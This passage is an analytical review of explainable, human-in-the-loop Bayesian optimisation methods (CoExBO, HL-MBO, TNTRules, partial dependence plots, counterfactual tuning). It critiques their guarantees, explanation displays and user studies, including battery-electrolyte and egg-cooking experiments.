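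| Setting | Standard score | With preferences, round 10 | With preferences, round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
| B | 76 | 66.5 | 74.9 |

In round 10, B's mean falls from 64 to 58 and its uncertainty from 6 to about 4.2. The modified formula therefore proposes A while the standard one proposes B, so the baker can choose between two different bakes. By round 40 both formulas propose B. If the surrogate's predictions never changed, the modified formula would switch to B in round 29, and from then on both proposals would be the same bake.

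### What the no-harm guarantee covers

Adachi and colleagues prove that the regret of the preference-based candidate approaches that of the standard candidate as the number of rounds grows. This happens because the weight on preferences shrinks to zero (see the table), so the two candidates become the same. The search therefore converges at the same long-run rate as the ordinary upper confidence bound, however bad the expert's advice. They call this a no-harm guarantee.

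The guarantee applies once γt² is much larger than 1. With γ at 0.01, γt² reaches 1 in round 10 and 25 in round 50. A lab that can run only ten tests would finish before the protection had much effect, and the developers acknowledge that short-term results may be worse than without the expert. When each test takes weeks, most of the practical risk is in those early rounds.

The decay also applies to good advice. An expert who works out in round 40 why one family of mixtures performs badly can make a small difference at most, because the two candidates will by then be close together. CoExBO limits the damage a person can do by limiting what they can change. This is reasonable if the expert mainly contributes a good starting point and the surrogate later catches up, but less suitable if the expert's useful knowledge comes from watching the experiments, for example by noticing that a sample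 has separated.

The theorem also makes a stronger claim about individual rounds, that accurate preferences make the regret smaller than the standard candidate's. The published proof doesn't establish this, because it takes the ratio of upper bounds on the two candidates' regrets, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller regret. The long-run result doesn't need this step, since it follows from the fact that the two formulas converge.

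In simulations, Adachi and colleagues replaced the expert with a program that was given the true value of each candidate with noise added. CoExBO beat six simpler methods on four of five mathematical test functions. The exception was a function with a single valley and no false peaks, where advice about which region to search is less useful. They also reversed the program's choices to imitate a hostile expert. After 100 rounds, the result was about as good as with no expert, within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but the weight on preferences is below 1% by then, so the search had a long time to recover. A comparison after ten rounds would have been a harder test.

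### What the expert sees

The screen shows four maps, one each for the mean and uncertainty of the surrogate and of the preference model. Each map covers the two parameters with the largest Shapley values, averaged across the two candidates. CoExBO draws a rectangle around the candidates and the best setting so far, then doubles its size to show the surrounding area. The expert can see whether a candidate lies close to earlier successes or in a region where the surrogate is uncertain.

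Bar charts beside the maps show how much each parameter contributes to the predicted mean, the uncertainty and the upper confidence bound at each candidate. These contributions use the same Shapley formula as ShapleyBO. Showing both candidates side by side makes the comparison that ShapleyBO leaves out much easier, but the expert has to subtract one set of bars from the other by eye.

The bars use an approximation of the exact acquisition score. An exact calculation would fix some parameters, let the others vary, and average the score, which includes averaging the uncertainty σ. To reduce computation, Adachi and colleagues instead average the variance σ² and take the square root, which always gives an equal or larger value. If two equally likely settings have uncertainties of 2 and 6, the average is 4, but the approximation gives √20, or about 4.5. Their formula for estimating the approximation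 appears to compute a different quantity, the uncertainty about the average of the two results, which would be about 3.2 if the errors were independent.

This changes the average setting with which the candidate is compared, and hence how much credit for exploration each parameter receives. It doesn't affect the shares of the predicted mean. It doesn't change the candidate's own uncertainty either, because nothing is left to average once every parameter is fixed. An expert who only wants to know which parameter matters most may never notice the difference, but one trying to understand why an odd mixture scored so highly could get a slightly wrong answer.

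The explanations have a larger gap for the preference-based candidate. The project's code page, *CoExBO* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2024), lists the surrogate and the standard upper confidence bound as what the Shapley values explain. The formula that selected this candidate also included the expert's preferences, which the bars leave out. The bars therefore show how the standard upper confidence bound rates the candidate, not why CoExBO proposed it. The preference maps fill some of this gap, since an expert can check whether the candidate lies in a region the preference model favours, but no display shows how much the preferences added to the candidate's score.

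After the test, CoExBO refits the surrogate and estimates the probability that the chosen setting was better than the other. The paper's example gives a probability of 0.761, with an uncertainty of 0.201, and the message "You probably made the right decision. Keep it up!" Only one of the two settings has been tested, so the estimate relies on the surrogate's prediction for the other.

If the purpose of a test is to learn, this feedback rewards the wrong thing, because an expert who took it seriously would come to avoid exploration. Suppose the baker accepts B and the cake scores 61. The surrogate still expects about 70 from A, so CoExBO would put the probability of a correct choice close to zero, even if the bake helped rule out the hot, short corner. In the paper's illustration, the user picks a candidate because it "explores more uncertain region", but the feedback depends on whether that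 candidate gave the higher result.

### Four researchers and two electrolytes

Four battery researchers tried CoExBO on two electrolyte systems. One contained ethylene carbonate, a common ingredient that they all knew. The other had methyl acetate instead, and none of them had worked with that combination. Both also contained two other solvents and the same lithium salt. The researchers could vary the concentration of the salt, the ratio of the two other solvents, and the share of ethylene carbonate or methyl acetate.

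Adachi and colleagues simulated the tests instead of making real mixtures. They fitted smooth curves to published conductivity measurements, treated the curves as the truth, and added random noise to each simulated test. This made the experiment affordable and meant that the best mixture was known, which is necessary for measuring regret. It also removed much of what an expert might contribute. The developers list three ways in which experts can help: pointing to a promising region at the start, supplying information that the chosen parameters leave out, and judging how noisy a measurement is. In this experiment the three parameters fully determined the conductivity, and a computer generated the noise, so only the first kind of help was really available.

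Over 50 trials, the experts and CoExBO together found good mixtures faster than the standard upper confidence bound did alone, even without explanations. With explanations, they reached the same accuracy 2.8 times as fast as the standard method on the familiar system and 12.5 times as fast on the unfamiliar one. Adachi and colleagues also report that explanations raised the experts' average selection accuracy. This is evidently the share of rounds in which they picked the mixture with the higher true conductivity.

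The speed-up of 12.5 compares experts who had explanations with an optimiser that had no expert, so it combines the benefit of the expert's knowledge with any benefit from the explanations. Isolating the effect of the explanations requires comparing the two conditions with experts. Adachi and colleagues plot this comparison but give no speed-up for it and report no statistical test. With four participants, one person who happened to do well could account for much of any difference.

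The same four people apparently worked on the same two systems with and without explanations, and the paper doesn't give the order. The order matters because someone who has already spent 50 trials looking for the best mixture of three ingredients will remember roughly where it was. If the explained session usually came second, practice alone could have produced higher accuracy and faster progress. If it came first, the true benefit may be larger than the reported one. Having half the researchers start with explanations and half without would have mostly solved the problem.

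It is also unclear how often each person repeated the task. The general description of the experiments mentions averages over ten repeats, but the appendix describes the accuracy curves as averages over four participants. Ten repeats of 50 rounds, for two systems and two conditions, would have required 2,000 choices from each researcher. One run of each combination, or 200 choices, seems much more likely. The acknowledgements thank two people for taking part, but it is unclear whether the other two participants included any of the authors.

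### What may have raised the accuracy

The explanations combined maps, Shapley values and feedback, and the experiment didn't measure their effects separately. Adachi and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the Shapley values. In the later rounds, when the two candidates were very similar, accuracy stayed steady with explanations but fluctuated widely without them. The researchers suggest that the numbers helped people distinguish small differences.

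A simpler account is possible because the maps show the surrogate's predicted mean around both candidates. An expert could raise their accuracy just by picking the candidate with the higher prediction, and this would work particularly well late in the search, when the surrogate has plenty of data. But an expert who did this would add nothing to the surrogate's prediction. A program that always picked the candidate with the higher predicted mean would be a useful comparison. If the experts with explanations were no more accurate than this program, there would be little reason to think they were combining the explanation with their own knowledge.

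Steady accuracy in the later rounds can't have mattered much to the search. The no-harm mechanism brings the candidates together, so a wrong choice in round 45 sets the search back very little. Only the early choices can save or waste many trials, and an average over all 50 rounds gives them no extra weight.

The explanations made almost no difference to how long a round took, and in both conditions the experts' decisions took up most of the time. The displays may have been easy to read, but it is equally possible that the experts glanced at them and decided as they would have without them.

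### How the experts used the explanations

The developers' brief notes on individual participants show how differently people responded to the same screen. One researcher at first relied heavily on the optimiser's suggestions, which Adachi and colleagues describe as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them adequately. They report that the explanations reduced this bias. They also cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for their accuracy had a similar effect, so the feedback may have helped as much as the Shapley values did.

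Another researcher kept trusting their own preferences even as the surrogate improved, and the explanations affected their accuracy only slightly. The no-harm mechanism still moved the search towards the standard optimiser by making the preferred option increasingly similar to the alternative. This protects the result but doesn't correct the researcher's judgement, so they might do just as badly in a system that allowed free overrides.

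The design may have encouraged both habits. In the paper's illustration of the screen, the labels identify one candidate as the optimiser's and the other as based on preferences. A person who trusts the machine can pick the optimiser's candidate every time, and a confident expert can pick the other, without looking at either mixture. Neutral labels in a random order would make it harder to choose by source.

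All four experts thought that the Shapley values agreed with their knowledge of chemistry. Most used the values for advice when they were unsure, but some ignored them because they only repeated what the expert already believed. This agreement may make people more comfortable with the optimiser, and it is some evidence that the surrogate had learned sensible relationships. It does not help much in choosing between two candidates, especially if both explanations look equally sensible. The feedback was the only feature that all four experts liked.

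Some participants expected an "oracle", an explanation that would lead them to the true best mixture. Adachi and colleagues call this unrealistic and say their explanations mainly make the optimiser's choice less mysterious and report its uncertainty honestly. The participants' misunderstanding is understandable, because the screen asks the expert which mixture is better and then explains why the optimiser proposed each one.

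### A version for fusion experiments

Luna Gutierrez and colleagues at Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the University of Rochester have adapted CoExBO for laser fusion, where a day's work may consist of ten shots. Their system, HL-MBO, still offers two candidates and keeps the preference model and the decay. It replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network already trained on related problems, so it can make useful predictions from a single result. It also replaces the upper confidence bound with a version of expected improvement.

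Luna Gutierrez and colleagues note that experts on complex tasks resist labelling random pairs from the whole search space because there are so many. HL-MBO therefore lets them first mark the regions they consider promising, and draws the pairs from there. This restriction applies only to the labelling, so the optimiser can still search elsewhere. Two physicists labelled 100 pairs in about an hour.

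With so few shots, the expert's influence has to fade faster. HL-MBO sets γ to 0.1, ten times CoExBO's value. The greatest possible weight on the expert's preferences is then:

| Round | CoExBO, γ = 0.01 | HL-MBO, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The faster decay makes the protection more relevant to a ten-shot search, but it means the physicists' preferences can outweigh the surrogate's predictions only in the first three rounds. The no-harm claim is weaker than CoExBO's. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues show that the weight on preferences goes to zero, so the search eventually behaves as if there were no preferences. They don't prove a convergence rate for the new surrogate and acquisition function, and CoExBO's proof was for the upper confidence bound.

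HL-MBO has a fuller set of displays. Heat maps show the predicted energy yield, the uncertainty and the acquisition score for two laser parameters at a time. For each candidate, bar charts divide all three quantities among the five parameters, once with Shapley values and once with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many small changes to a setting, records how the model's output responds, and fits a simple, usually linear, formula to the results. The parameters' coefficients are the explanation.

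Luna Gutierrez and colleagues present disagreement between the two methods as an advantage because it gives experts complementary views. The methods do measure different things. A Shapley value compares the setting with an average one, while LIME estimates the effect of a small change from that setting. An oven at its ideal temperature could have a large Shapley value for temperature and a LIME coefficient of almost zero, because a small change in either direction makes little difference.

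This makes proposals particularly hard to explain. The optimiser chooses the setting with the highest acquisition score, and if the score is smooth, its slope there is zero in every direction unless the proposal lies at the edge of the allowed range. Where the slope is zero, LIME's bars for the score depend heavily on how far from the proposal it samples. A physicist who doesn't know this could take a short bar to mean that a parameter was irrelevant to the choice. The bars for predicted yield or uncertainty may still be informative, because those quantities usually peak elsewhere. With an upper confidence bound, the bars for yield and uncertainty would add up to the bars for the score, but they don't with expected improvement, which this system uses.

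Real experts used HL-MBO, but the shots were simulated. Two fusion physicists chose between the candidates during the search. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues report that the physicists checked the bars against known physical sensitivities before accepting a suggestion or overriding it, which again meant choosing the other candidate. To simulate the shots, the team ran 50,000 settings through a physics program. They changed the program's assumptions between the practice problems and the final one to imitate the mismatch between simulation and reality.

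On that final problem, HL-MBO reached the best setting in 4 shots, compared with 9 for the other methods. The paper calls this a 44% improvement, though going from 9 shots to 4 is a 56% reduction. Much of the gain may come from the practice problems and the new acquisition function. The comparisons were designed to assess those two features, and none of them removed the explanations. For the superconductor, molecule and machine-learning tasks, a program made the choices, as in CoExBO's simulations, and did not use the bar charts.

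The physicists' experience therefore shows that experts can fit such displays into their work, with about 20 seconds of computing per round, but it doesn't show that the displays improved any decisions. The team could have tested this without using the laser, by giving some physicists the same simulated target and candidates without the explanations.

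## Machine tuning: rules, effect plots and what-if questions about a finished search

An engineer setting up an industrial laser may let an optimiser find good settings on a simple simulator and then adjust them by hand on the real machine, which never behaves quite like the simulation. By then the search is over, so the engineer wants to know which settings are worth adjusting and how far each can move before the results get worse, not whether to run another test.

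The laser example comes from *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (Chakraborty, Seifert and Wirth, 2024; revised 2025). After a search has finished, the paper's method, TNTRules (short for "tune–no-tune rules"), describes the searched space as a list of ranges. ShapleyBO and CoExBO instead explain individual proposals.

### How TNTRules builds a rule

TNTRules first draws settings uniformly at random from the allowed ranges, between 200 and 1,600 of them in the paper's experiments. It doesn't rely on the settings the optimiser has already tested, because these are too few and cluster around the good settings. For each sampled setting, it gets the surrogate's predicted mean and uncertainty, which requires no new tests of the machine.

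Next, TNTRules groups similar samples. Each sample starts as its own cluster, and TNTRules keeps merging the two clusters that fit together best until only one is left. The merges form a tree, and every branch is a possible region. To decide where to cut the tree, TNTRules calculates the variance of the predicted means within a branch. If the variance is at or below a threshold, the branch becomes one region. Otherwise, TNTRules splits it further. A separate search chooses the threshold.

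This variance measures how much the predictions differ across a region, not how uncertain the surrogate is about them. If the surrogate predicts equally mediocre cakes throughout an untested corner, the variance there is low even when σ is large.

TNTRules then turns each region into a rule. The lowest and highest value of each parameter among the region's samples become its range. The predicted result runs from the lowest value of μ − 2σ in the region to the highest value of μ + 2σ. For the baker's oven, a rule might be:

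IF temperature is 170 to 185 °C AND time is 32 to 40 minutes, THEN the score is 62 to 76

The surrogate predicts that any cake baked within these ranges will score between 62 and 76. The ranges form a box, but good settings often form another shape. If hotter bakes need to be shorter, the good settings lie along a diagonal, and the box also includes bakes that are both hot and long.

The program ranks the rules by a weighted sum of four quantities. Coverage (weight 0.2) is the share of the search space inside the box. Support (0.2) measures how well the rule matches the sampled data, and confidence (0.1) is support divided by coverage. Relevance (0.5) is the highest log-likelihood that the surrogate gives to any sample in the box. Chakraborty and colleagues introduced relevance to find the regions most likely to contain the best settings. However, a Gaussian process gives its own predictions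 the highest likelihood where σ is smallest. If TNTRules scores those predictions, relevance favours well-tested regions, which are often good because the optimiser concentrates its tests in good regions. The regions where the optimiser makes exploratory proposals would tend to rank low and drop off the list.

Finally, TNTRules checks how sensitive the surrogate's prediction is to each parameter within the box. It labels a parameter "tune" if adjusting it may improve the result, and "no tune" otherwise. The baker might see:

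No tune: time. Tune: temperature in [170, 185]

Following this advice, the baker would leave the baking time alone and try temperatures between 170 and 185 °C. The "no tune" label applies only inside the box, so a time far outside it, such as two hours, would still affect the cake a great deal.

### The automated evaluation

Chakraborty and colleagues tested TNTRules on five mathematical functions whose lowest points they knew, and on six tasks in which an optimiser had tuned a neural network's hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how fast the network learns. They compared it with RXBO, their earlier rule finder, and with two general tools, decision rules and RuleXAI.

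The evaluation used three measures. Correctness, the measure of fidelity, was how often the surrogate's prediction fell within the stated interval for settings drawn at random from inside the rules' boxes. Compactness was the number of rules. Completeness was the number of parameter conditions in the longest rule divided by the number of parameters in the problem, with 1 as the ideal.

On the mathematical functions, TNTRules needed between one and six rules and scored at least 0.98 for correctness. The neural-network tasks separated the methods more clearly. Each cell gives the number of rules, then the correctness:

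| Network and data | TNTRules | RXBO | Decision rules | RuleXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 23; 0.85 | 62; 0.80 | 141; 0.02 | 42; 0.01 |
| MLP, house prices | 22; 0.82 | 34; 0.61 | 154; 0.01 | 34; 0.01 |
| ResNet, handwritten digits | 3; 1.00 | 55; 0.97 | 1,000; 0.93 | 117; 0.86 |
| ResNet, small photographs | 12; 1.00 | 57; 0.99 | 1,000; 0.98 | 106; 0.72 |
| XceptionNet, handwritten digits | 4; 1.00 | 69; 0.99 | 56; 0.98 | 141; 0.99 |
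| XceptionNet, small photographs | 5; 0.81 | 21; 0.80 | 977; 0.84 | 130; 0.14 |

TNTRules and RXBO both scored 1 for completeness on all six tasks. The other two tools often scored above 1 because they repeated a parameter several times in one rule. The paper reports that TNTRules beat every other method on all three measures. However, decision rules scored slightly higher for correctness on the last task, but needed 977 rules to do so.

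Five rules are clearly easier to read than 977, but the three measures don't penalise wide intervals. A single rule that covers the whole search space and gives an interval wide enough to include every prediction, such as "any temperature and any time will score between 0 and 100", would get a perfect result on all three measures and be useless to the baker. TNTRules favours tighter boxes when it chooses its threshold, so its rules are surely better than this, but the scores can't show how much better. The average width of the intervals would have been a useful fourth measure.

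The result also depends on the weights in the ranking. In one check on the house-price task, five slightly different sets of weights produced between 30 and 56 rules instead of about 22, and correctness fell below 0.8 each time. So an engineer could get a noticeably different explanation of the same search from the same surrogate.

Correctness measures how well the rules match the surrogate, not the machine. In the revised paper, Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that rules can accurately describe a surrogate that fits badly and still be of little use. They expect a bad fit to produce wide intervals, which is reasonable as long as the surrogate's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. This evaluation involved no users, but Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues later tested the rules on people with a virtual egg cooker in a 2025 paper, *Explanation format does not matter; but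 explanations do*.

### Effect plots and the optimiser's uneven sampling

An older way to summarise a search is to plot the effect of one parameter at a time. To draw a partial dependence plot for oven temperature, a program fixes the temperature, averages the surrogate's predicted mean over all baking times, and repeats this for each temperature:

effect(temperature) = average of μ(temperature, time) over all times

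The Shapley calculation for setting B, the hot, short bake, already used one point on this curve. With the temperature fixed at B's value and the time allowed to vary, the average predicted score was 62.

*Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) showed that these plots can mislead after an efficient search. The optimiser tests mostly in promising regions, so the surrogate's predictions are poor elsewhere, but the plot gives all predictions equal weight.

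Suppose that nearly all the baker's tests were short or moderate bakes, and that long bakes make up half the range. Raising the temperature from 180 to 200 °C actually loses 10 points on the shorter bakes and 30 on the long ones, an average loss of 20. The surrogate correctly predicts the 10-point loss, but it has almost no data on long bakes and wrongly predicts a gain of 16 there. The plot averages −10 and +16 and shows a gain of 3. A baker who trusted the plot would turn the oven up, even though the surrogate predicts a loss for the shorter bakes, which are the ones that matter.

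This happened in one of the paper's experiments, where an optimiser tuned a neural network on a dataset called *shuttle*. The plot showed the error rising as the maximum number of units in the network increased, but the reference curve, from a model trained on 2,000 randomly chosen configurations, showed it falling. Someone reading the plot would have picked a smaller network when a larger one was better.

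Moosbauer and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is a confidence band around the curve, based on σ² averaged over the same settings as the prediction. This method ignores the way errors can cancel, so the band is at least as wide as an exact calculation would give. They prefer it because the exact calculation depends more on having the right kernel.

A band can show the baker that the temperature plot is unreliable, but it doesn't provide a better one. The other remedy is to split the search space into regions with similar patterns of uncertainty and draw a separate plot for each. In the oven example, the program might split the bakes by time. The plot for shorter bakes would show the correct 10-point loss because it would leave out the bad guesses about long ones.

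The team tried this on 35 classification tasks, with seven hyperparameters and 200 tests per search. In the region containing the best setting found, the bands were on average 31% to 52% narrower than for the whole space, depending on the hyperparameter. Agreement with the reference curve, measured by a score that also takes the band into account, improved by 12% to 25%. The gains varied widely, and the method can make agreement worse. On a mathematical function with five parameters and very little exploration, three splits made the bands 33% narrower but the agreement about 2% worse. A narrow band around a wrong curve is more dangerous than a wide one, because the reader has less reason to doubt it. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, a 2026 survey, still lists the uncertainty of explanations as a challenge, along with the choice of explanation method.

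More exploration gave more reliable plots in these experiments, because the optimiser spread its tests more evenly. People who override every exploratory proposal may therefore get less reliable plots as well as a worse search. TNTRules has the same problem with thinly tested regions. It samples the surrogate evenly, but this adds predictions, not test data, in those regions.

A plot of one parameter also hides interactions. If a high temperature is good for short bakes and bad for long ones, the average may be flat. Moosbauer and colleagues suggest plotting two parameters together, and *HyperSHAP* (2025) uses Shapley values to explain interactions between hyperparameters.

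### Asking what would have to change

With rules and plots, the user still has to work out what to do. With a counterfactual query, the user names a result and the program looks for settings that should produce it. Manai, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual User Guidance for Improving Transparent Hyperparameter Tuning*, give the example "What changes would increase model quality by 20%?"

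Their system first runs a long search with Optuna, a tuning program, and records every configuration and its score. It then fits a new model to this log to predict scores. The user sets conditions, such as how much training data is available and whether missing a positive case is worse than a false alarm, and the system picks a logged configuration that meets them. A counterfactual tool, either DiCE or CFNOW, then varies the hyperparameters until the predicted score falls in the range the user wants. Finally, the system trains the real model with the suggested settings to check the prediction.

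The worked example concerns a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The user asked for an F1 score between 0.70 and 0.80. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. The starting configuration had a predicted F1 of about 0.716, which was already in the target range. DiCE returned 16 alternatives, and the one printed in full had a predicted score of 0.718. The example shows that DiCE can find different settings of similar quality, but it doesn't test the question about a 20% improvement.

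The predictions were also much less accurate on the other three datasets. The table shows the average F1 that the fitted model predicted for ten suggested configurations, and the average after actual training:

| Dataset | Variation explained (R²) | DiCE: predicted, actual | CFNOW: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.92 | 0.719, 0.721 | 0.636, 0.715 |
| Bank marketing | 0.70 | 0.670, 0.864 | 0.574, 0.386 |
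| Breast cancer | 0.40 | 0.456, 0.895 | 0.497, 0.000 |
| Phishing websites | 0.43 | 0.639, 0.940 | 0.494, 0.932 |

The large differences for DiCE happen to favour the user, but they are still errors. CFNOW's suggestions for the breast cancer data had a predicted F1 of almost 0.5, but the model they produced was useless by this measure. Manai and colleagues attribute the poor predictions partly to uneven sampling, because Optuna concentrates on improving the score and many configurations scored near the maximum or near zero. Only the income data had a good spread of results. The final training step is therefore essential, and with it each answer takes about as much computation as a few more tests.

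The paper presents these queries as a way to learn about human actions too, such as labelling more data. But the tools in the tested system held the user's conditions fixed and changed only the hyperparameters. To learn the value of more labels, someone would have to change that condition, run the query again and compare the answers. The researchers also note that more than about three alternatives may overwhelm people, and they didn't test the system with users.

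### What this offers someone judging a live proposal

All of these methods can be used before the search is finished. Moosbauer and colleagues suggest that a data scientist could look at the plots partway through and narrow or widen the allowed ranges. The baker could likewise ask for rules after the seventh bake, while the optimiser's proposal B is awaiting a decision.

The rule above covers the moderate settings around A, which the baker prefers, but not B. If the list includes a rule for B's corner, that rule's interval is wide and starts lower. Because the rules leave out the acquisition function, the baker would reasonably conclude that B is a mistake. Changing k from 2 to 1 switches the proposal from B to A but leaves the rules and effect plots unchanged, so they can't explain why the optimiser proposed either one.

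The counterfactual system is even further from the optimiser's decision, because its predictions come from a model fitted to the log afterwards, which Optuna never used to choose a test. Its answers might be excellent advice about hyperparameters without explaining why Optuna tried a particular setting.

Proposals can also follow patterns that have little to do with where good settings lie. *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that an optimiser guided by variance has an implicit policy about where to explore. For example, uncertainty is often high at the edges of the allowed range because a setting there has tested neighbours on only one side. A baker who saw several proposals at the oven's maximum temperature might think the optimiser had found something promising there, when it was mostly reducing uncertainty at the edge of the range.

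The effect plot would relate more directly to the optimiser's decision if it showed the acquisition score instead of the predicted mean. The baker could then see which temperatures currently score highest for testing, but because the plot averages over all baking times, it still wouldn't explain why a particular temperature and time were chosen.

Rules explain more of a proposal if the optimiser uses them to choose it. *PromiseTune* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a program for configuring software that learns rules from the tests so far, such as "BZip2 is on and the block size is at least 5 but below 10" for the file compressor 7z. In each round, it uses a statistical test of cause and effect to discard rules that don't seem to improve performance. It then draws candidates only from the regions that the remaining rules describe, and tests the one with the highest expected improvement. If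 a user asks why the program tried a block size of 8, the rule is a true but partial answer. The program also chose that configuration because it had the highest expected improvement of the candidates. Across 12 software systems, the program's average rank was 42% better than that of the best of 11 other tuners, so readable rules need not make the search worse.

A description of the searched space can still help with an override in other ways. A baker who knows that the paper lining scorches above 200 °C can check the recommended ranges against that limit once and correct the allowed range, instead of rejecting hot proposals one by one. A rule that contradicts what the baker knows about cakes may reveal a bad measurement or a poor surrogate. The baker can also use the rules to find a strong alternative to compare with B.

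After the last test, exploration has no further value, because no later bake can benefit from it. The baker choosing a recipe to use every day, like the engineer adjusting the laser, needs to know which settings give good results and how much room there is for error, and k no longer affects the answer.

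## The egg-cooking experiment: 213 people with and without explanations

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the TNTRules explanations on people who, like the laser engineer, had a rough setting from an optimiser and had to finish the tuning by hand. Experienced machine tuners are hard to recruit in large numbers, so the researchers invented an egg-cooking machine and paid members of the public to operate it online. The final sample was 213 people, compared with four battery researchers and two fusion physicists in the earlier studies.

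### The cooking task

Participants had to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. A formula calculates the cooking time from six parameters: the egg's mass, thermal properties, yolk-to-white ratio and starting temperature, the temperature at the edge of the yolk, and the altitude. Any time between 4 minutes 20 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds counted as perfect. Otherwise the machine reported that the egg was undercooked, slightly undercooked, slightly overcooked or overcooked. A real cook can't change the egg or the altitude, but participants could adjust most of the parameters with sliders, so they had to find a combination of interacting settings that worked.

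Each egg came with a table of recommended settings, and the sliders started at those values. The recommendations were deliberately wrong, so that participants had something to correct. For the ostrich egg, they give a cooking time of nearly nine minutes by the paper's formula, about twice the target.

After practising with a chicken egg, everyone cooked three eggs with only the table to help them, then three more with the table and an explanation. They had up to five trials per egg. The ostrich, emu, goose, duck, turkey and pigeon eggs came in random order, so neither set of three was easier on average.

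The explanation was a rule list, a text or a bar chart, with 71 people randomly assigned to each format. The rule list named the parameters to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others. The text gave the same advice in sentences that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked. In the bar chart, colours separated the parameters to tune from those to leave alone, and the bars showed how strongly each parameter was likely to affect the result.

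| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| Average trials needed | 2.39 | 1.47 (rules), 1.56 (chart), 1.72 (text) |
| Felt they understood the recommendations (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| Felt they understood the machine (1–5) | 3.12 | 3.70 |
| Total trust score (19–95) | 58.6 | 61.2 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 64.8 | 58.6 |
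| Effort (0–100) | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Overall task load (0–100) | 44.8 | 44.1 |

Every change in the table is statistically significant except the one in overall task load. None of the differences between the three formats is significant. The paper counts trials from 0 to 4, so its averages apparently leave out the successful attempt.

The paper also reports average success rates of 0.32 without explanations and 0.59 with them, which it describes as means of the participants' individual rates. Since everyone cooked three eggs in each block, those means should equal the pooled rates of 29% and 54%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it hardly affects the result, because the success rate with explanations is about 1.85 times the rate without them in both cases.

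### Three eggs of practice

Chakraborty and colleagues call the experiment between-subjects, meaning that they compared separate groups of people. They did so for the three formats, but to test having an explanation against having none, they compared each person's first three eggs with the same person's last three.

Participants had used the sliders and seen the feedback on four eggs, including the chicken egg, before the explanations appeared. The researchers made the eggs very different so that nobody could reuse a solution, but participants could still learn how the machine behaves, for example that a higher yolk-to-white ratio means a longer cooking time, or that a small change in the thermal setting has a large effect.

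The existing data could show roughly how much practice mattered, but the paper doesn't report success rates egg by egg. If people did better on the third unexplained egg than on the first, practice was helping, and some of that improvement would probably have continued into the second block. Practice alone seems unlikely to have nearly doubled the success rate in so few eggs, but measuring its share of the 25-point gain would require a group that cooked all six eggs without explanations.

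### Ranges close to the answer

For the ostrich egg, the explanation advised participants to leave the mass, altitude and thermal setting alone and to adjust the other three parameters within these ranges:

| Parameter | Full range | Recommended value | Range in the explanation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yolk-to-white ratio | 0.4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Egg temperature (°C) | 0 to 35 | 32 | 32 to 34 | 34 |
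| Yolk temperature (°C) | 60 to 90 | 63 | 61 to 62 | 62 |

Two of the three recommended values lie outside the ranges in the explanation, so the explanation corrected the recommendation instead of justifying it. It is as if the baker asked why the optimiser chose 200 °C and was told to try between 170 and 175 °C, which is useful to know but isn't a reason for choosing 200 °C.

Counted in whole degrees and tenths of the ratio, the ranges leave only 12 combinations, two of which produce a perfect egg according to the formula. Someone who tried five of the 12 at random would succeed 68% of the time, without using the feedback or knowing anything about the optimiser. The full ranges of the same three parameters allow 7,812 combinations, of which fewer than one in 100 gives a perfect egg. This calculation covers a single egg and assumes that people didn't change the other settings, but it shows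 that the narrower ranges alone could have produced a gain as large as the one in the experiment.

The researchers tried to prevent people from simply copying the explanation by designing the ranges so that the midpoint would not solve the task. For the ostrich egg, the midpoint gives an undercooked egg after less than three minutes. Participants still had to search, but in a much smaller space. The paper's other printed example, apparently for the turkey egg, gives a mass range of 70 to 74 grams, when the correct value is 73 and the slider runs from 20 to 300.

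The result still matters for machine tuning, because the engineer with the laser wants this kind of advice. The experiment is good evidence that accurate ranges help people finish a search, although we can't tell from it how much they help. But it isn't evidence that people do better because they understand the optimiser, since the explanation didn't cover why the optimiser had recommended a ratio of 0.8.

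### No proposal to accept

The recommendations were also fixed in advance. The optimiser didn't learn from a participant's failed eggs or propose another setting, so a recommendation could never be a deliberate experiment like the baker's setting B. Participants couldn't accept a recommendation as it stood, because the "Cook" button stayed inactive until they changed something. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether explanations help people tell good proposals from bad ones.

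Chakraborty and colleagues say they found no evidence of over-reliance on the explanations. They report that 55.7% of the successes came from people who tried only values inside the ranges, while the rest also involved values outside them. But every explanation in the experiment was truthful, so a person who followed them blindly would have looked sensible.

Going outside the recommended ranges doesn't show careful judgement either, because each egg has many solutions. A participant who ignored both temperatures and lowered the ostrich egg's ratio from 0.8 to 0.66 would have cooked it perfectly, with the yolk temperature still outside its recommended range. The figures also exclude failures, where unhelpful reliance would be easiest to find.

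### Chart, rules or text

The paper's title says that the format of an explanation doesn't matter, which is more than the data can show. Individual success rates in the explained block had a standard deviation of 0.32, so with 71 people in each group, the difference between two formats has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. The true difference would have to be about 15 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that is more than half of the gain the paper attributes to explanations. The researchers could have tested for equivalence by deciding beforehand how large a difference would matter in practice and checking whether the data ruled it out.

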